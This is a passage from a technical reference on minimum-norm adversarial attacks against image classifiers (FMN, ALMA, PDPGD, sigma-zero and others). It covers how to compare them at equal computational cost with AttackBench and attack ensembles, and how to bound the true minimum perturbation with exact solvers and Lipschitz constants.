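DeepFool's median in the same test was lower still, at 0.266, though it failed on 1.5% of images. Rounding may explain part of the difference, because the DDN runs rounded every image to 256 levels, so their perturbations had to be large enough to survive rounding. A perturbation of size 0.32 spread evenly over the network's 268,203 input values would change each by about a sixth of a level, and rounding would remove it completely.

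### FMN: the same idea for four norms

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues extends DDN to other norms. It uses the smallest gap, $g_r$, instead of cross-entropy and estimates its first radius from the gradient. For an $\ell_p$ norm with $p\ge1$ and its dual $\ell_q$, it runs as follows:

1. Set $\delta=0$ and $\varepsilon=0$, with no best perturbation $\delta^\star$ yet.
2. For $i=1,\dots,N$:
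   1. Run one forward and one backward pass at $x+\delta$ to obtain the smallest gap $g_r$ and its gradient $u=\nabla g_r$.
   2. Set the radius:
      - If $g_r\ge0$ and the search has not yet found a misclassified point, set $\varepsilon\leftarrow\|\delta\|_p+g_r/\|u\|_q$.
      - If $g_r\ge0$ and it has found one, set $\varepsilon\leftarrow(1+\gamma_i)\,\varepsilon$.
      - If $g_r<0$, save $\delta$ as $\delta^\star$ if it is the smallest so far, then set $\varepsilon\leftarrow\min\{(1-\gamma_i)\,\varepsilon,\ \|\delta^\star\|_p\}$.
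   3. Take a step: $\delta\leftarrow\delta-\alpha_i\,u/\|u\|_2$.
   4. If $\|\delta\|_p>\varepsilon$, project $\delta$ onto the ball of radius $\varepsilon$.
   5. Clip $x+\delta$ to the valid range.
3. Return $x+\delta^\star$.

Both step sizes decrease along a cosine curve. For the radius, it is

$$\gamma_i=\gamma_N+\tfrac12(\gamma_0-\gamma_N)\Bigl(1+\cos\frac{i\pi}{N}\Bigr).$$

Pintor and colleagues start $\gamma$ at 0.05 or 0.3 and end it at 0.0001, so the oscillations around the boundary gradually die out.

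FMN's first radius is the linearised distance to the runner-up. In the three-rival example, this is the distance to A, which is 1, so FMN starts out towards the wrong class. When the gap is exactly linear, the first radius ends exactly on the tie, which fails the test $g_r<0$. When the gap is curved, the radii can approach the boundary without crossing it. DeepFool's steps can do the same, but FMN's pseudocode has no equivalent of DeepFool's 2% overshoot.

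A later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), starts with an infinite radius, so the constraint does not limit the search at first. This allows a long first step like the one from A to B in the example. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) had already made the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule selectable, but kept the same rule for the radius. Tuning these choices takes extra runs, which should count towards the total computation unless many images share the tuned settings.

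Projecting onto a ball instead of always rescaling to its surface matters most for sparse perturbations, because rescaling them makes nearby points harder to explore. The $\ell_2$ projection shortens the perturbation, the $\ell_\infty$ projection limits each value separately, and the $\ell_0$ projection keeps only the $\varepsilon$ largest changes. The $\ell_1$ projection needs a dedicated algorithm, which takes little time compared with a pass through a large network.

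The initial step size $\alpha_0$ needs the most attention. FMN divides the gradient by its $\ell_2$ length for every norm, so each pixel changes very little per step under $\ell_\infty$. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried values from 10 to 1,000 for $\ell_\infty$ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and from 1 to 10 for the other norms.

FMN can also start from an image of another class. It first runs a ten-step binary search along the line between the two images to find a misclassified point near the boundary. Starting from this point gives FMN a different initial rival class, which a small random displacement rarely does. With many classes, however, the user has to choose which class the starting image comes from.

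Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images, tuning both on 20 others. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks at a fixed perturbation size.

| Norm and size | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, FMN | VGG-16, PGD | VGG-16, FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$, 1.0 | 31.4 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 39.8 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.15 | 61.7 | 65.8 | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.0004 | 51.0 | 55.2 | 49.0 | 49.0 |

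FMN matched or beat PGD at perturbation sizes that FMN had not been given in advance. But these networks were trained normally, and their decision boundaries are very close to the inputs. An $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.0004 is a tenth of one level in an 8-bit image, so the results are little evidence of how FMN performs on robust ImageNet networks.

Changing the projection adapts FMN to other limits. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how much the $\ell_1$ version can change each input value. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a total $\ell_1$ budget of 20, FMN succeeded on 89.7% of images without the limit and 88.8% with a limit of 8/255, while the median of the largest change to any value fell by 84%. Across the attacks they tested, enforcing the limit during the search gave success rates up to 88 percentage points higher than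 clipping the finished perturbation. Clipping causes a similar problem for $\ell_1$ DeepFool.

### APGD_min: a fixed-budget attack with a moving radius

Scionis and colleagues turned APGD, the automatic version of PGD, into a minimum-norm attack, APGD_min. It starts from the same first-order estimate as FMN. It shrinks the radius towards the norm of the best perturbation after a success and expands it after a failure, changing the step size in proportion. At set checkpoints, the attack can halve the step size and return to the best misclassified point.

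APGD_min works with $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, and its loss can be cross-entropy or a rescaled margin loss. For $\ell_1$, it changes only some of the values at each step and projects onto the intersection of the ball and the valid pixel range. A standard run has 500 steps, or 1,000 passes. Its published ImageNet results come from ensembles of attacks. The smallest ensemble uses 4,000 passes per image, of which APGD_min uses 2,900 under $\ell_1$ and 3,200 under $\ell_\infty$.

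### ALMA: a penalty weight that adjusts itself

Methods that use a radius must project the perturbation onto a ball of that radius, which is easy for the usual norms but not for every measure of distance. The Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks (ALMA) of Rony and colleagues returns to a penalty, but updates its weight at every step. Because it doesn't need this projection, it can minimise any differentiable distance. They tested it with $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$, the colour difference CIEDE2000 and LPIPS, which compares images by the features that a neural network extracts from them.

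ALMA divides the smallest gap by the difference between the highest and third-highest of all the scores. This ratio, $y$, is positive while the classification is correct and doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The attack minimises the distance plus a penalty $P(y)$:

$$P(y)=\begin{cases}\mu y+\mu\nu y^2+\tfrac16\nu^2y^3 & \text{if } y\ge0,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu y}{1-\nu y} & \text{if } y<0.\end{cases}$$

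The weight $\mu$ is the slope of the penalty at the boundary, and $\nu$ controls how quickly the slope increases with distance from the boundary on the correctly classified side and decreases on the other side. At each step, ALMA moves $\mu$ towards the slope at the current point, so $\mu$ rises while the input is correctly classified and falls after it crosses the boundary. In the three-rival example, $y$ is 0.5 at the origin. With $\mu$ and $\nu$ both starting at 1, the slope there is 2.125, so $\mu$ begins to rise.

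Setting $\mu$ directly to the new slope makes $\mu$ jump, so ALMA averages the new slope with earlier values. For one MNIST image, averaging reduced the final $\ell_2$ size from 2.13 to 1.71. Every ten steps, the attack multiplies $\nu$ by 1.2 if it has found no misclassified point and $y$ has not fallen by at least 5%.

Dividing by a score difference can send the search in a poor direction. At the origin of the example, the ratio is $(1-x_1)/(2-4x_2)$. Decreasing $x_2$ lowers B's score, which reduces the ratio, so the first direction is $(0.45,\,-0.89)$, mostly away from the nearest boundary. This effect disappears as the smallest gap approaches zero, but by then the search may already be heading toward A.

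The user mainly has to choose the number of steps and the size of the first step. A tenth of the expected distance usually works for the first step. On the three ImageNet ResNet-50 networks, ALMA changed the decision on every image. Under $\ell_2$, the geometric mean of the networks' median perturbation sizes was 0.38 after 100 steps and 0.35 after 1,000. Under $\ell_1$, it fell from 19.79 to 12.10, so 100 steps are too few for that norm.

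### PDGD and PDPGD: updating both sides at once

*PDPGD* (2021) treats the problem as a game between two players. One chooses the perturbation to minimise a weighted sum of its size and the misclassification loss, and the other chooses the weight to maximise that sum. The second player gains by giving more weight to the misclassification loss while the input is correctly classified, and to the perturbation's size once the input crosses the boundary. Primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD) updates the perturbation and the weight together, so one run replaces the series of runs in the Carlini–Wagner attack.

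PDGD covers $\ell_2$, which has a useful gradient, but other norms need a different step. The $\ell_0$ norm, for instance, counts changed values, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere because slightly altering a value that has already changed doesn't affect the count. Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) therefore uses the gradient only for the loss and reduces the norm with a direct formula. For $\ell_1$, the formula moves every change towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. For $\ell_0$, it removes small changes and leaves large ones alone, and for $\ell_\infty$, it trims the largest changes to a common level.

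PDPGD's main settings are the step sizes for the perturbation and the weight. When Scionis and colleagues ran it under $\ell_0$ on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they replaced its abrupt cut-off with a formula based on a smoother measure of sparsity, because this gave sparser perturbations.

### σ-zero: approximating the number of changed values

σ-zero is a specialised $\ell_0$ attack. It replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that has a gradient:

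$$\|\delta\|_0\approx\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_j^2}{\delta_j^2+\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma=0.001$, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack minimises this sum together with the gap in score between the true class and the highest-scoring other class, and it ignores the gap once the input is misclassified. After each step, it sets every change smaller than a cut-off to zero. The cut-off rises if the input is misclassified, which removes more changes, and falls if it is not.

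The main settings are $\sigma$, the initial cut-off and the step size. A smaller $\sigma$ approximates the true count more closely but makes the gradient less informative for large changes. Scionis and colleagues include σ-zero in their $\ell_0$ ensembles for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and run it for up to 500 steps from each starting point.

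## Comparing methods at equal cost

A paper that introduces an attack usually reports smaller perturbations than earlier attacks found, but the attacks were often given different amounts of computation. A fair comparison gives each attack the same amount, which requires a unit for measuring computation.

### Iterations, seconds and passes

Iterations are a poor unit because their content varies so much. With 1,000 classes, one iteration takes this many passes:

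| Method | Passes per iteration |
|---|---|
| DDN, FMN or ALMA | 2 |
| Targeted FAB | 3 |
| DeepFool with nine rivals | 10 |
| DeepFool with all rivals | 1,000 |
| Standard FAB with all rivals | 1,001 |

A hundred iterations can therefore mean 200 passes or 100,100. Restarts and searches over a penalty weight multiply the total again.

Running time in seconds is how long the user waits, but it depends on the network, the hardware and the code. In *AttackBench*, σ-zero made almost the same number of passes on two CIFAR-10 networks but took 4.3 seconds on one and 292 on the other. The code also made a difference under $\ell_\infty$, where Foolbox's version of BIM, an early form of PGD, took 692 seconds with 1,988 passes, while another library's PGD took 282 seconds with 1,990. When both attacks handled one image at a time, they took 10.2 and 10.0 seconds. The difference in large batches probably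 comes from the search over perturbation sizes, because only one of the tested libraries lets each image in a batch have its own perturbation limit.

Counting forward and backward passes avoids most of these problems. The benchmark wraps the network in code that counts every forward and backward call for each image. Once an image has used up its budget, the wrapper returns the correct class and a zero gradient, so the attack can keep running but makes no more progress. The wrapper also keeps the smallest successful perturbation, since some attack code returns the last one.

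This way of counting can understate the computation an attack uses on a classifier with many classes, because it counts calls to the network and a batched Jacobian computes all its rows in one call. That call would probably be logged as a single backward pass, although it does the arithmetic of $K$ passes. Three full DeepFool steps on ImageNet would then appear as seven passes instead of 3,001, including the final check of the decision. Standard FAB would get 666 iterations out of 2,000 passes, whereas counting each row as a pass would allow fewer than two. Comparisons of attacks on large label sets should therefore count the rows that each backward call computes.

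Even without batching, two implementations of the same attack can have different pass counts. Under $\ell_2$, DeepFool averaged 269 forward and 1,341 backward passes in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and 256 forward and 255 backward passes in Foolbox. Both implementations compare ten classes by default. The counts would fit if the Toolbox runs the network forward twice per step and Foolbox runs it forward again for every class.

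Counting passes also misses computation done outside the network. On ImageNet under $\ell_1$, APGD made fewer forward passes than PDPGD (693 against 999) but took three times as long. It makes sense to report both passes and seconds, and to rank methods by passes unless they do a lot of computation outside the network.

### Twenty attacks within 2,000 passes

*AttackBench* covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations from six libraries and the original researchers' code. It tests them on five CIFAR-10 networks, using all 10,000 test images, and on four ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images. Each attack is allowed up to 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 steps of a method that needs one gradient per step. On ImageNet, the same budget covers only two full comparisons of all the rival classes.

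#### The optimality score

To score an attack, the benchmark first builds a best-known robustness curve by taking, for each image, the smallest distance that any attack found. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the perturbation size at which this curve reaches zero, $A^\star$ the area under it, and $A$ the area under the attack's own curve up to $\varepsilon_0$. With $\rho(0)$ as the accuracy on unperturbed images, the score is

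$$\xi=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A^\star}.$$

An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0. The final score is the average over networks.

The area under a robustness curve is the average distance, with any distance above $\varepsilon_0$ counted as $\varepsilon_0$. The five images from the start of this reference have minimal distances of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. Their average is 0.6, $\varepsilon_0$ is 1.4 and $\rho(0)$ is 0.8, so $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0$ is 1.12. If an attack finds distances of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.6, the last counts as 1.4, so the average is 0.67 and the score is $(1.12-0.67)/(1.12-0.6)$, or 87%.

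Now suppose that the fifth image is much more robust, with a minimal distance of 5, and that the attack finds nothing closer. The errors on the other images are the same as before, but the score rises to 97% because one robust image has extended the scale. A score of 99% therefore doesn't mean that the perturbations are 1% too large. The score is useful mainly for ranking attacks on the same networks and images.

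#### The leading attacks

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| $\ell_1$ | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| $\ell_2$ | DDN, 92.9% | DDN, at least 98.1% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

Some of these leads are negligible. APGD also scored 92.9% under $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, and 97.5% under $\ell_\infty$. The higher scores on ImageNet don't show that attacks work better there, because the benchmark tested far fewer implementations (nine under $\ell_2$, compared with 42 on CIFAR-10) and a best-known curve from a smaller pool is easier to match. The benchmark also left out implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10, so it was unlikely to identify a method that is worthwhile only with many classes.

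The $\ell_2$ result for DDN conflicts with another comparison. On a normally trained ImageNet ResNet-50, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured a median perturbation of 0.17 for DDN after 1,000 gradients, and 0.10 for ALMA after only 100. The results probably conflict because the two comparisons used different settings. If their DDN rounded images to 256 levels, as in DDN's original experiments, that alone could greatly affect perturbations this small.

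Targeted APGD is the only attack in the benchmark that aims at chosen classes. It tries several of them and keeps the best result, so it allows a rough test of targeting with ten classes and with a thousand.

| Norm | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 90.9% | 85.4% | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| $\ell_2$ | 92.9% | 92.2% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
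| $\ell_\infty$ | 97.5% | 97.6% | 97.0% | 99.2% |

Under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, targeting made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and added about two points on ImageNet. Separate searches may matter more when there are more rival classes, but the networks and some of the implementations also differ between the two datasets, so the number of classes may not explain the larger gain. Under $\ell_1$, targeting lowered the score on both datasets. The targets share the roughly 200 passes that the benchmark allows APGD at each perturbation size it tries, and $\ell_1$ searches tend to need many steps.

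#### Attacks that stop by themselves

Methods given the same maximum number of passes may use very different numbers of them. DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point, and Foolbox's version scored 40.6% under $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10 after about 511 of its 2,000 passes. DDN scored 92.9% using nearly all of them. The comparison is valid for someone who can run 2,000 passes, but it doesn't show how DDN would have done with 511.

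Some attacks perform much worse on a short budget. On the robust MNIST network that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested, cutting FMN from 1,000 iterations to 100 lowered its success rate from 89% to 67.8%, and the same cut made ALMA's median perturbation four times larger. Scores at a single budget don't show such differences, so it is better to record the best distance at several points during each run, for example after 50, 200 and 1,000 passes.

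#### Different code for the same attack

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. APGD scored 90.9% under $\ell_1$ on CIFAR-10 in its original code, but 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The Toolbox runs five random starts by default instead of one, so the attack used up its passes on the first few perturbation sizes and never reached the smaller ones.

On ImageNet it was the original code that did badly.

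| APGD on ImageNet | Original code | Adversarial Library |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 36.2% | 95.9% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 39.1% | 97.0% |

The original used cross-entropy by default, while Adversarial Library used a rescaled margin loss. The benchmark notes this difference but does not test whether it accounts for the whole gap.

Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two scores separately and then subtract them, although one backward pass from the difference gives the same result. For targeted FAB with nine targets, computing the gradients separately raises the total from 2,727 passes to 3,627. Some implementations also had bugs; for instance, Torchattacks' DeepFool crashed on batches containing certain labels.

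Users can make the same measurements on their own networks with the AttackBench Python package, which has optional wrappers for several attack libraries. Before a large evaluation, it is worth running a short trial that logs passes and distances for two implementations of an attack.

### Dividing one budget among several attacks

No attack in the benchmark found the smallest perturbation for every image, so it helps to run several and keep the best result for each image. Scionis and colleagues decide how many passes each attack should get by measuring how much it adds to the others.

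The researchers used 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each network and norm. They chose the allocations using 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13. The pool had seven attacks: PDPGD, PDGD, FMN, APGD_min, ALMA, DDN and σ-zero. Each attack had an untargeted run and nine targeted runs, one towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and most also had five random restarts. A run could take up to 500 steps, or 1,000 passes, and they recorded its best distance every ten passes.

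With those records, they could calculate the result of any allocation without running the attacks again. A greedy procedure then builds the ensemble:

1. Start with no passes for any run.
2. Consider every permitted way of raising one run's allocation to a higher multiple of 100.
3. Divide the resulting gain in the average optimality score by the number of passes added.
4. Make the change with the highest ratio, and repeat until the budget is used up or nothing improves the score.

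Gaining 0.4 points for 200 passes is a better use of passes than gaining 0.9 points for 600, because the gain per pass is larger. A restart can receive passes only if the same attack's untargeted run has some. A run towards one target can't receive more passes than the run towards the target with the next-higher score.

Scionis and colleagues stopped the procedure at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Each ensemble extends the smaller ones, so a user can start with a small one and continue later.

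#### Comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes and interpolated between them to obtain a full curve. The table gives the number of held-out networks, out of 13, on which the ensemble's optimality score matched or exceeded AutoAttack's.

| Norm | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| $\ell_2$ | 12 | 12 | 12 |
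| $\ell_\infty$ | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The ensembles do best under $\ell_2$, where 4,000 passes are enough on all but one network. A single AutoAttack run at the standard perturbation size took between 372 and 7,006 passes on these networks (and 7,566 on one of the 17 networks used to choose the allocations). The whole curve required ten runs, so AutoAttack used more passes than the ensembles in many of these comparisons.

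The comparison changes for a user who cares about only one perturbation size. AutoAttack skips an image once it has found a misclassification, so it is quick on fragile networks. On the five held-out ImageNet networks under $\ell_2$, it never averaged more than 3,231 passes, fewer than the smallest ensemble, but it left more images correctly classified. On one network, 20.3% of images were still correctly classified after AutoAttack, compared with 16.8% after the 4,000-pass ensemble and 15.5% after the largest. Under $\ell_\infty$, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, with robust accuracy 0.2 points lower on average than even the 12,000-pass ensemble's.

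#### What the allocations suggest about targeting

The share of the budget that went to targeted runs varies sharply by norm.

| Norm | Targeted, 4,000 passes | Targeted, 8,000 | Targeted, 12,000 | Restarts, 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | 0% | 35% | 43% | 42% |
| $\ell_1$ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| $\ell_2$ | 0% | 28% | 39% | 33% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 73% |

At 4,000 passes, the procedure chose no targeted runs for any norm, because different attacks and random restarts gave more improvement per pass. Targeting became worthwhile under $\ell_0$ and $\ell_2$ only after those gains had shrunk, and it was rarely worthwhile under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. Under $\ell_\infty$, the procedure allocated only 100 passes to targeting, all towards the runner-up class, which an untargeted search with the margin loss would usually move towards anyway.

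The procedure is biased against targeting because it looks only one change ahead and can't add a lower-ranked target before the higher-ranked ones. If only the fifth target leads to a smaller perturbation, the first four bring no improvement, so the procedure doesn't add them and never reaches the fifth. Linearised distances, which MALT uses to order targets, might put the useful target first, but this experiment ranked targets only by score.

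We also can't tell from the allocations how the value of targeting depends on the number of classes. The procedure maximised the average score over 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks, so the ten-class CIFAR-10 networks had 71% of the weight. Nine targets cover every other class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of the other classes on ImageNet. A separate allocation for the ImageNet networks would be more informative, and the recorded distances should be enough to compute one.

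The held-out results are only weak evidence that targeted runs help more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because the ImageNet networks seem to benefit more from extra computation of any kind. Under $\ell_2$, going from 4,000 to 12,000 passes raised the average optimality score by 1.0 points on ImageNet and 0.55 on CIFAR-10, and more than half of the added passes went to targeted runs. Under $\ell_\infty$, almost none of the added passes went to targeted runs, but the gain was still larger on ImageNet, at 0.5 points compared with 0.14 on CIFAR-10.

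The pool also excludes DeepFool, SuperDeepFool and FAB. All seven attacks in the pool follow a single gradient per step, so the experiment doesn't test whether comparing linearised distances to the rival classes would improve an ensemble.

### A pass budget for 1,000 ImageNet images

The table below gives the compute needed to measure one norm on 1,000 ImageNet images, assuming 10 milliseconds per pass and no batching. Both DeepFool rows are based on three steps and include the final forward pass that confirms the new decision. FAB runs for 100 iterations per target.

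| Method | Passes per image | Passes in total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, all 999 rivals | 3,001 | 3.0 million | 8.3 hours |
| DeepFool, nine rivals | 31 | 31,000 | 5 minutes |
| Targeted FAB, nine targets | 2,727 | 2.7 million | 7.6 hours |
| One 500-step run with one gradient per step | 1,000 | 1.0 million | 2.8 hours |
| Smallest ensemble | 4,000 | 4.0 million | 11 hours |
| Middle ensemble | 8,000 | 8.0 million | 22 hours |
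| Largest ensemble | 12,000 | 12.0 million | 33 hours |

Full DeepFool is hard to justify, because the same number of passes would allow three 500-step runs on every image. On the normally trained ResNet-50, ALMA reached a median of 0.10 in 200 passes, whereas DeepFool stopped at 0.31. DeepFool probably used a shortlist there, but comparing more rival classes wouldn't have corrected the direction of its steps. The full comparison is better used to check the shortlist on a small sample.

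DeepFool with nine rivals takes so little compute that it can be run alongside almost any other attack. It takes 41 passes, including a line search of ten forward passes, so running it before a 500-step attack and keeping the smaller distance adds about 4% to the total number of passes. SuperDeepFool takes a similar amount of compute, at 37 gradients per image on the ResNet-50 plus the forward passes.

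Targeted FAB with nine targets takes nearly as many passes as three single-gradient runs. No published experiment compares the two on ImageNet with the same number of passes. Given the results for targeted APGD, a reasonable alternative is to use those passes for three runs of the same single-gradient attack, one untargeted and two targeted at different rival classes.

With 100,000 classes, only the first row would change, assuming that a pass takes the same time. Full DeepFool would need 300 million passes, or about 35 days. The other rows would stay the same because those methods skip nearly all of the additional classes, so an equal number of passes doesn't mean an equal chance of finding the nearest boundary.

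### Stopping early

A fixed-budget attack can stop as soon as it succeeds, and sometimes also when it is certain to fail. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, use the fact that each step of $\ell_\infty$ PGD with a fixed step size depends only on the current point. If the attack returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same loop forever, so it can stop there without changing the result.

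They tested this on five defended ImageNet networks with a limit of 1,000 iterations. Stopping early left robust accuracy unchanged and cut the number of iterations by 42% to 92%. On one network, the attack on the full test set took 2.7 million iterations instead of 29.1 million. Nearly all the savings came from images on which PGD failed, since successful attacks needed a median of only three iterations. On two of four CIFAR-100 networks, the rule reduced iterations by less than 2%.

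The rule doesn't apply to the minimum-norm attacks in the budget above. FMN and DDN change their radius and step size as they run, so they may take a different step when they return to the same point. They also can't stop at the first successful perturbation.

For these attacks, the evidence for shorter runs is indirect. In the 12,000-pass ensembles, the untargeted FMN run received 100 passes under $\ell_1$ and 200 under $\ell_0$, out of a possible 1,000. Scionis and colleagues explain that running such attacks for longer rarely improves the perturbation. This applies to an ensemble, where other runs may already have found a smaller perturbation, so it doesn't show that 50 iterations are enough when FMN is run alone.

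To decide whether a new defence improves on an established one, Scionis and colleagues suggest attacking the new network with the 4,000-pass ensemble first. Further passes can only lower its robustness curve, so if the curve already lies below the established network's 12,000-pass curve at every perturbation size, the user can reject the new defence. This saves the other 8,000 passes per image, or 22 hours for 1,000 images at the rate used above.

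They demonstrate this with two CIFAR-10 networks under $\ell_\infty$, and say that no additional query can reverse the outcome. This is true of queries spent on the new network, but more queries on the established one could still lower its curve. If 12,000 passes badly overestimated the established network's robustness, the rejected network might be more robust.

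## How far the result may be from the true minimum

Every attack returns an upper bound, so the true minimum may be smaller than the best distance found. It may be smaller even when several attacks agree, because most of them follow the same gradients from the same starting point and can all miss the same boundary. To find out how much smaller the minimum could be, one needs a lower bound, which is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the classifier's decision.

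### When attacks agree on the wrong answer

Suppose the original three-rival example has a fourth rival, D, with a score of $-3.2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-3.2+20x_1^2$ when $x_1$ is negative. D ties with the current class at $(-0.4,\,0)$, so the minimal $\ell_2$ distance is 0.4. But D's gradient at the origin is zero, so its linearised distance is infinite and even a run targeted at D has no gradient to follow. The other rivals' gradients all point up or to the right, and DeepFool, SuperDeepFool and FAB all end at B's boundary, at a distance of 0.5. The perturbation ends on the boundary and is perpendicular to it, so checking for these two properties doesn't reveal the error.

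Random restarts do expose it. FAB begins each restart at half the best distance found so far, which here is 0.25 from the origin. D has the smallest linearised distance at about 30% of the points at that radius.

The usual signs of a shared failure are gradients that are zero or nearly zero at many inputs, distances that keep shrinking as one adds restarts or targets, and gradient-free attacks, such as Square Attack, that find smaller perturbations than gradient-based ones. If none of these appears, the result is more believable but still unproven.

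On small networks, an exact solver can show how much an attack misses. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compares PGD with exact answers on MNIST under $\ell_\infty$. The table covers four networks with the same architecture, each trained to resist perturbations of the size shown. The last column counts only images that the network classifies correctly without perturbation.

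| Perturbation size | Error without perturbation | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

These misses probably make the error in distance look larger than it is. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to fail on an image whose minimal distance was close to the largest perturbation allowed, so allowing a slightly larger one would often have been enough. This is consistent with Marro and Lombardi's finding that the best of seven attacks overestimated the minimal distance by 2% to 5%.

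Networks can also be deliberately built to contain adversarial examples that PGD has difficulty finding. SoundnessBench, a benchmark described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), uses such networks to test whether verification software wrongly declares these inputs safe.

### A lower bound from Lipschitz constants

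A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If $L_k$ is a Lipschitz constant of the gap to rival $k$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes that gap by at most $L_k\|\delta\|_p$. Reaching a tie means closing the whole gap, so $L_k\|\delta\|_p$ must be at least $g_k(x)$. Therefore

$$d_k\ \ge\ \frac{g_k(x)}{L_k},\qquad \|\delta^\star\|_p\ \ge\ \min_{k\neq c}\frac{g_k(x)}{L_k}.$$

For a smooth gap, the smallest valid $L_k$ is the largest dual norm of its gradient anywhere. The safe stopping rule for shortlists uses the same inequality.

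In the original three-rival example, without D, the gaps are 1, 2 and 3.4, and their gradients have constant lengths 1, 4 and 5. The lower bound depends heavily on the constant used.

| Constant | Value | Lower bound on the $\ell_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|
| A separate one for each gap | 1, 4 and 5 | 0.5 |
| One shared by all the gaps | 5 | 0.2 |
| One derived from the whole list of scores | 8.63 | 0.116 |

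Separate constants give the exact minimum here because the scores are linear. The shared constant gives 0.2 because it divides A's small gap by C's steep gradient, even though no single rival has both.

The last row applies when the only known constant is for the whole list of scores: the greatest Euclidean distance the list can move per unit change in the input, which is 6.11 in the example. A gap is the difference between two entries of the list, so it can change by up to $\sqrt2$ times the distance the list moves.

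Another option is to find a Lipschitz constant for each score and add the constants of the two scores whose difference is the gap. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses this sum to choose the spacing of a grid of test inputs. If the spacing is small enough relative to the gaps, checking the grid points gives the minimal distance with an error of at most half the spacing, measured in the chosen norm. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input values that can change.

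Adding the constants also ignores any change that the two scores share. If we add $10x_1$ to every score in the example, the gaps stay the same, but the current class's constant becomes 10 and A's becomes 11. These sum to 21, so the lower bound falls to 0.048.

#### Why more classes make a shared constant worse

A shared constant must be at least as large as the slope of the steepest of the $K-1$ gaps, so adding a class can raise it but never lower it. Suppose the three-rival example gains a rival E with the score $-100+50x_1$. E's boundary is 2 away, too far to affect the minimum, but the shared constant rises from 5 to 50 and the lower bound falls from 0.2 to 0.02. With a separate constant for each gap, the bound stays at 0.5.

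With 1,000 classes, each image has 999 rival classes, and any of them could be like E. Pairwise constants avoid this problem and are easy to compute when the last layer is linear. If $L_h$ is an $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant of the features, then $L_h\|w_c-w_k\|_2$ is a valid Lipschitz constant for the gap to rival $k$. Only $L_h$ is hard to compute, and the rest is arithmetic on the last layer's weights. Pairwise constants help most with near-synonymous labels, which often have both a small gap and similar weights.

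#### Finding a constant for a network

$L_h$ is hard to compute. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and uses the product of the layers' constants instead. The product is a valid upper bound but can be very loose, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. If this mismatch makes each of 20 layers' factors 1.5 times too large, the product is about 3,300 times too large.

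*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. One remedy is to build the network from layers with known, small constants. The 1-Lipschitz networks whose feature distances give a lower bound in one forward pass are built this way.

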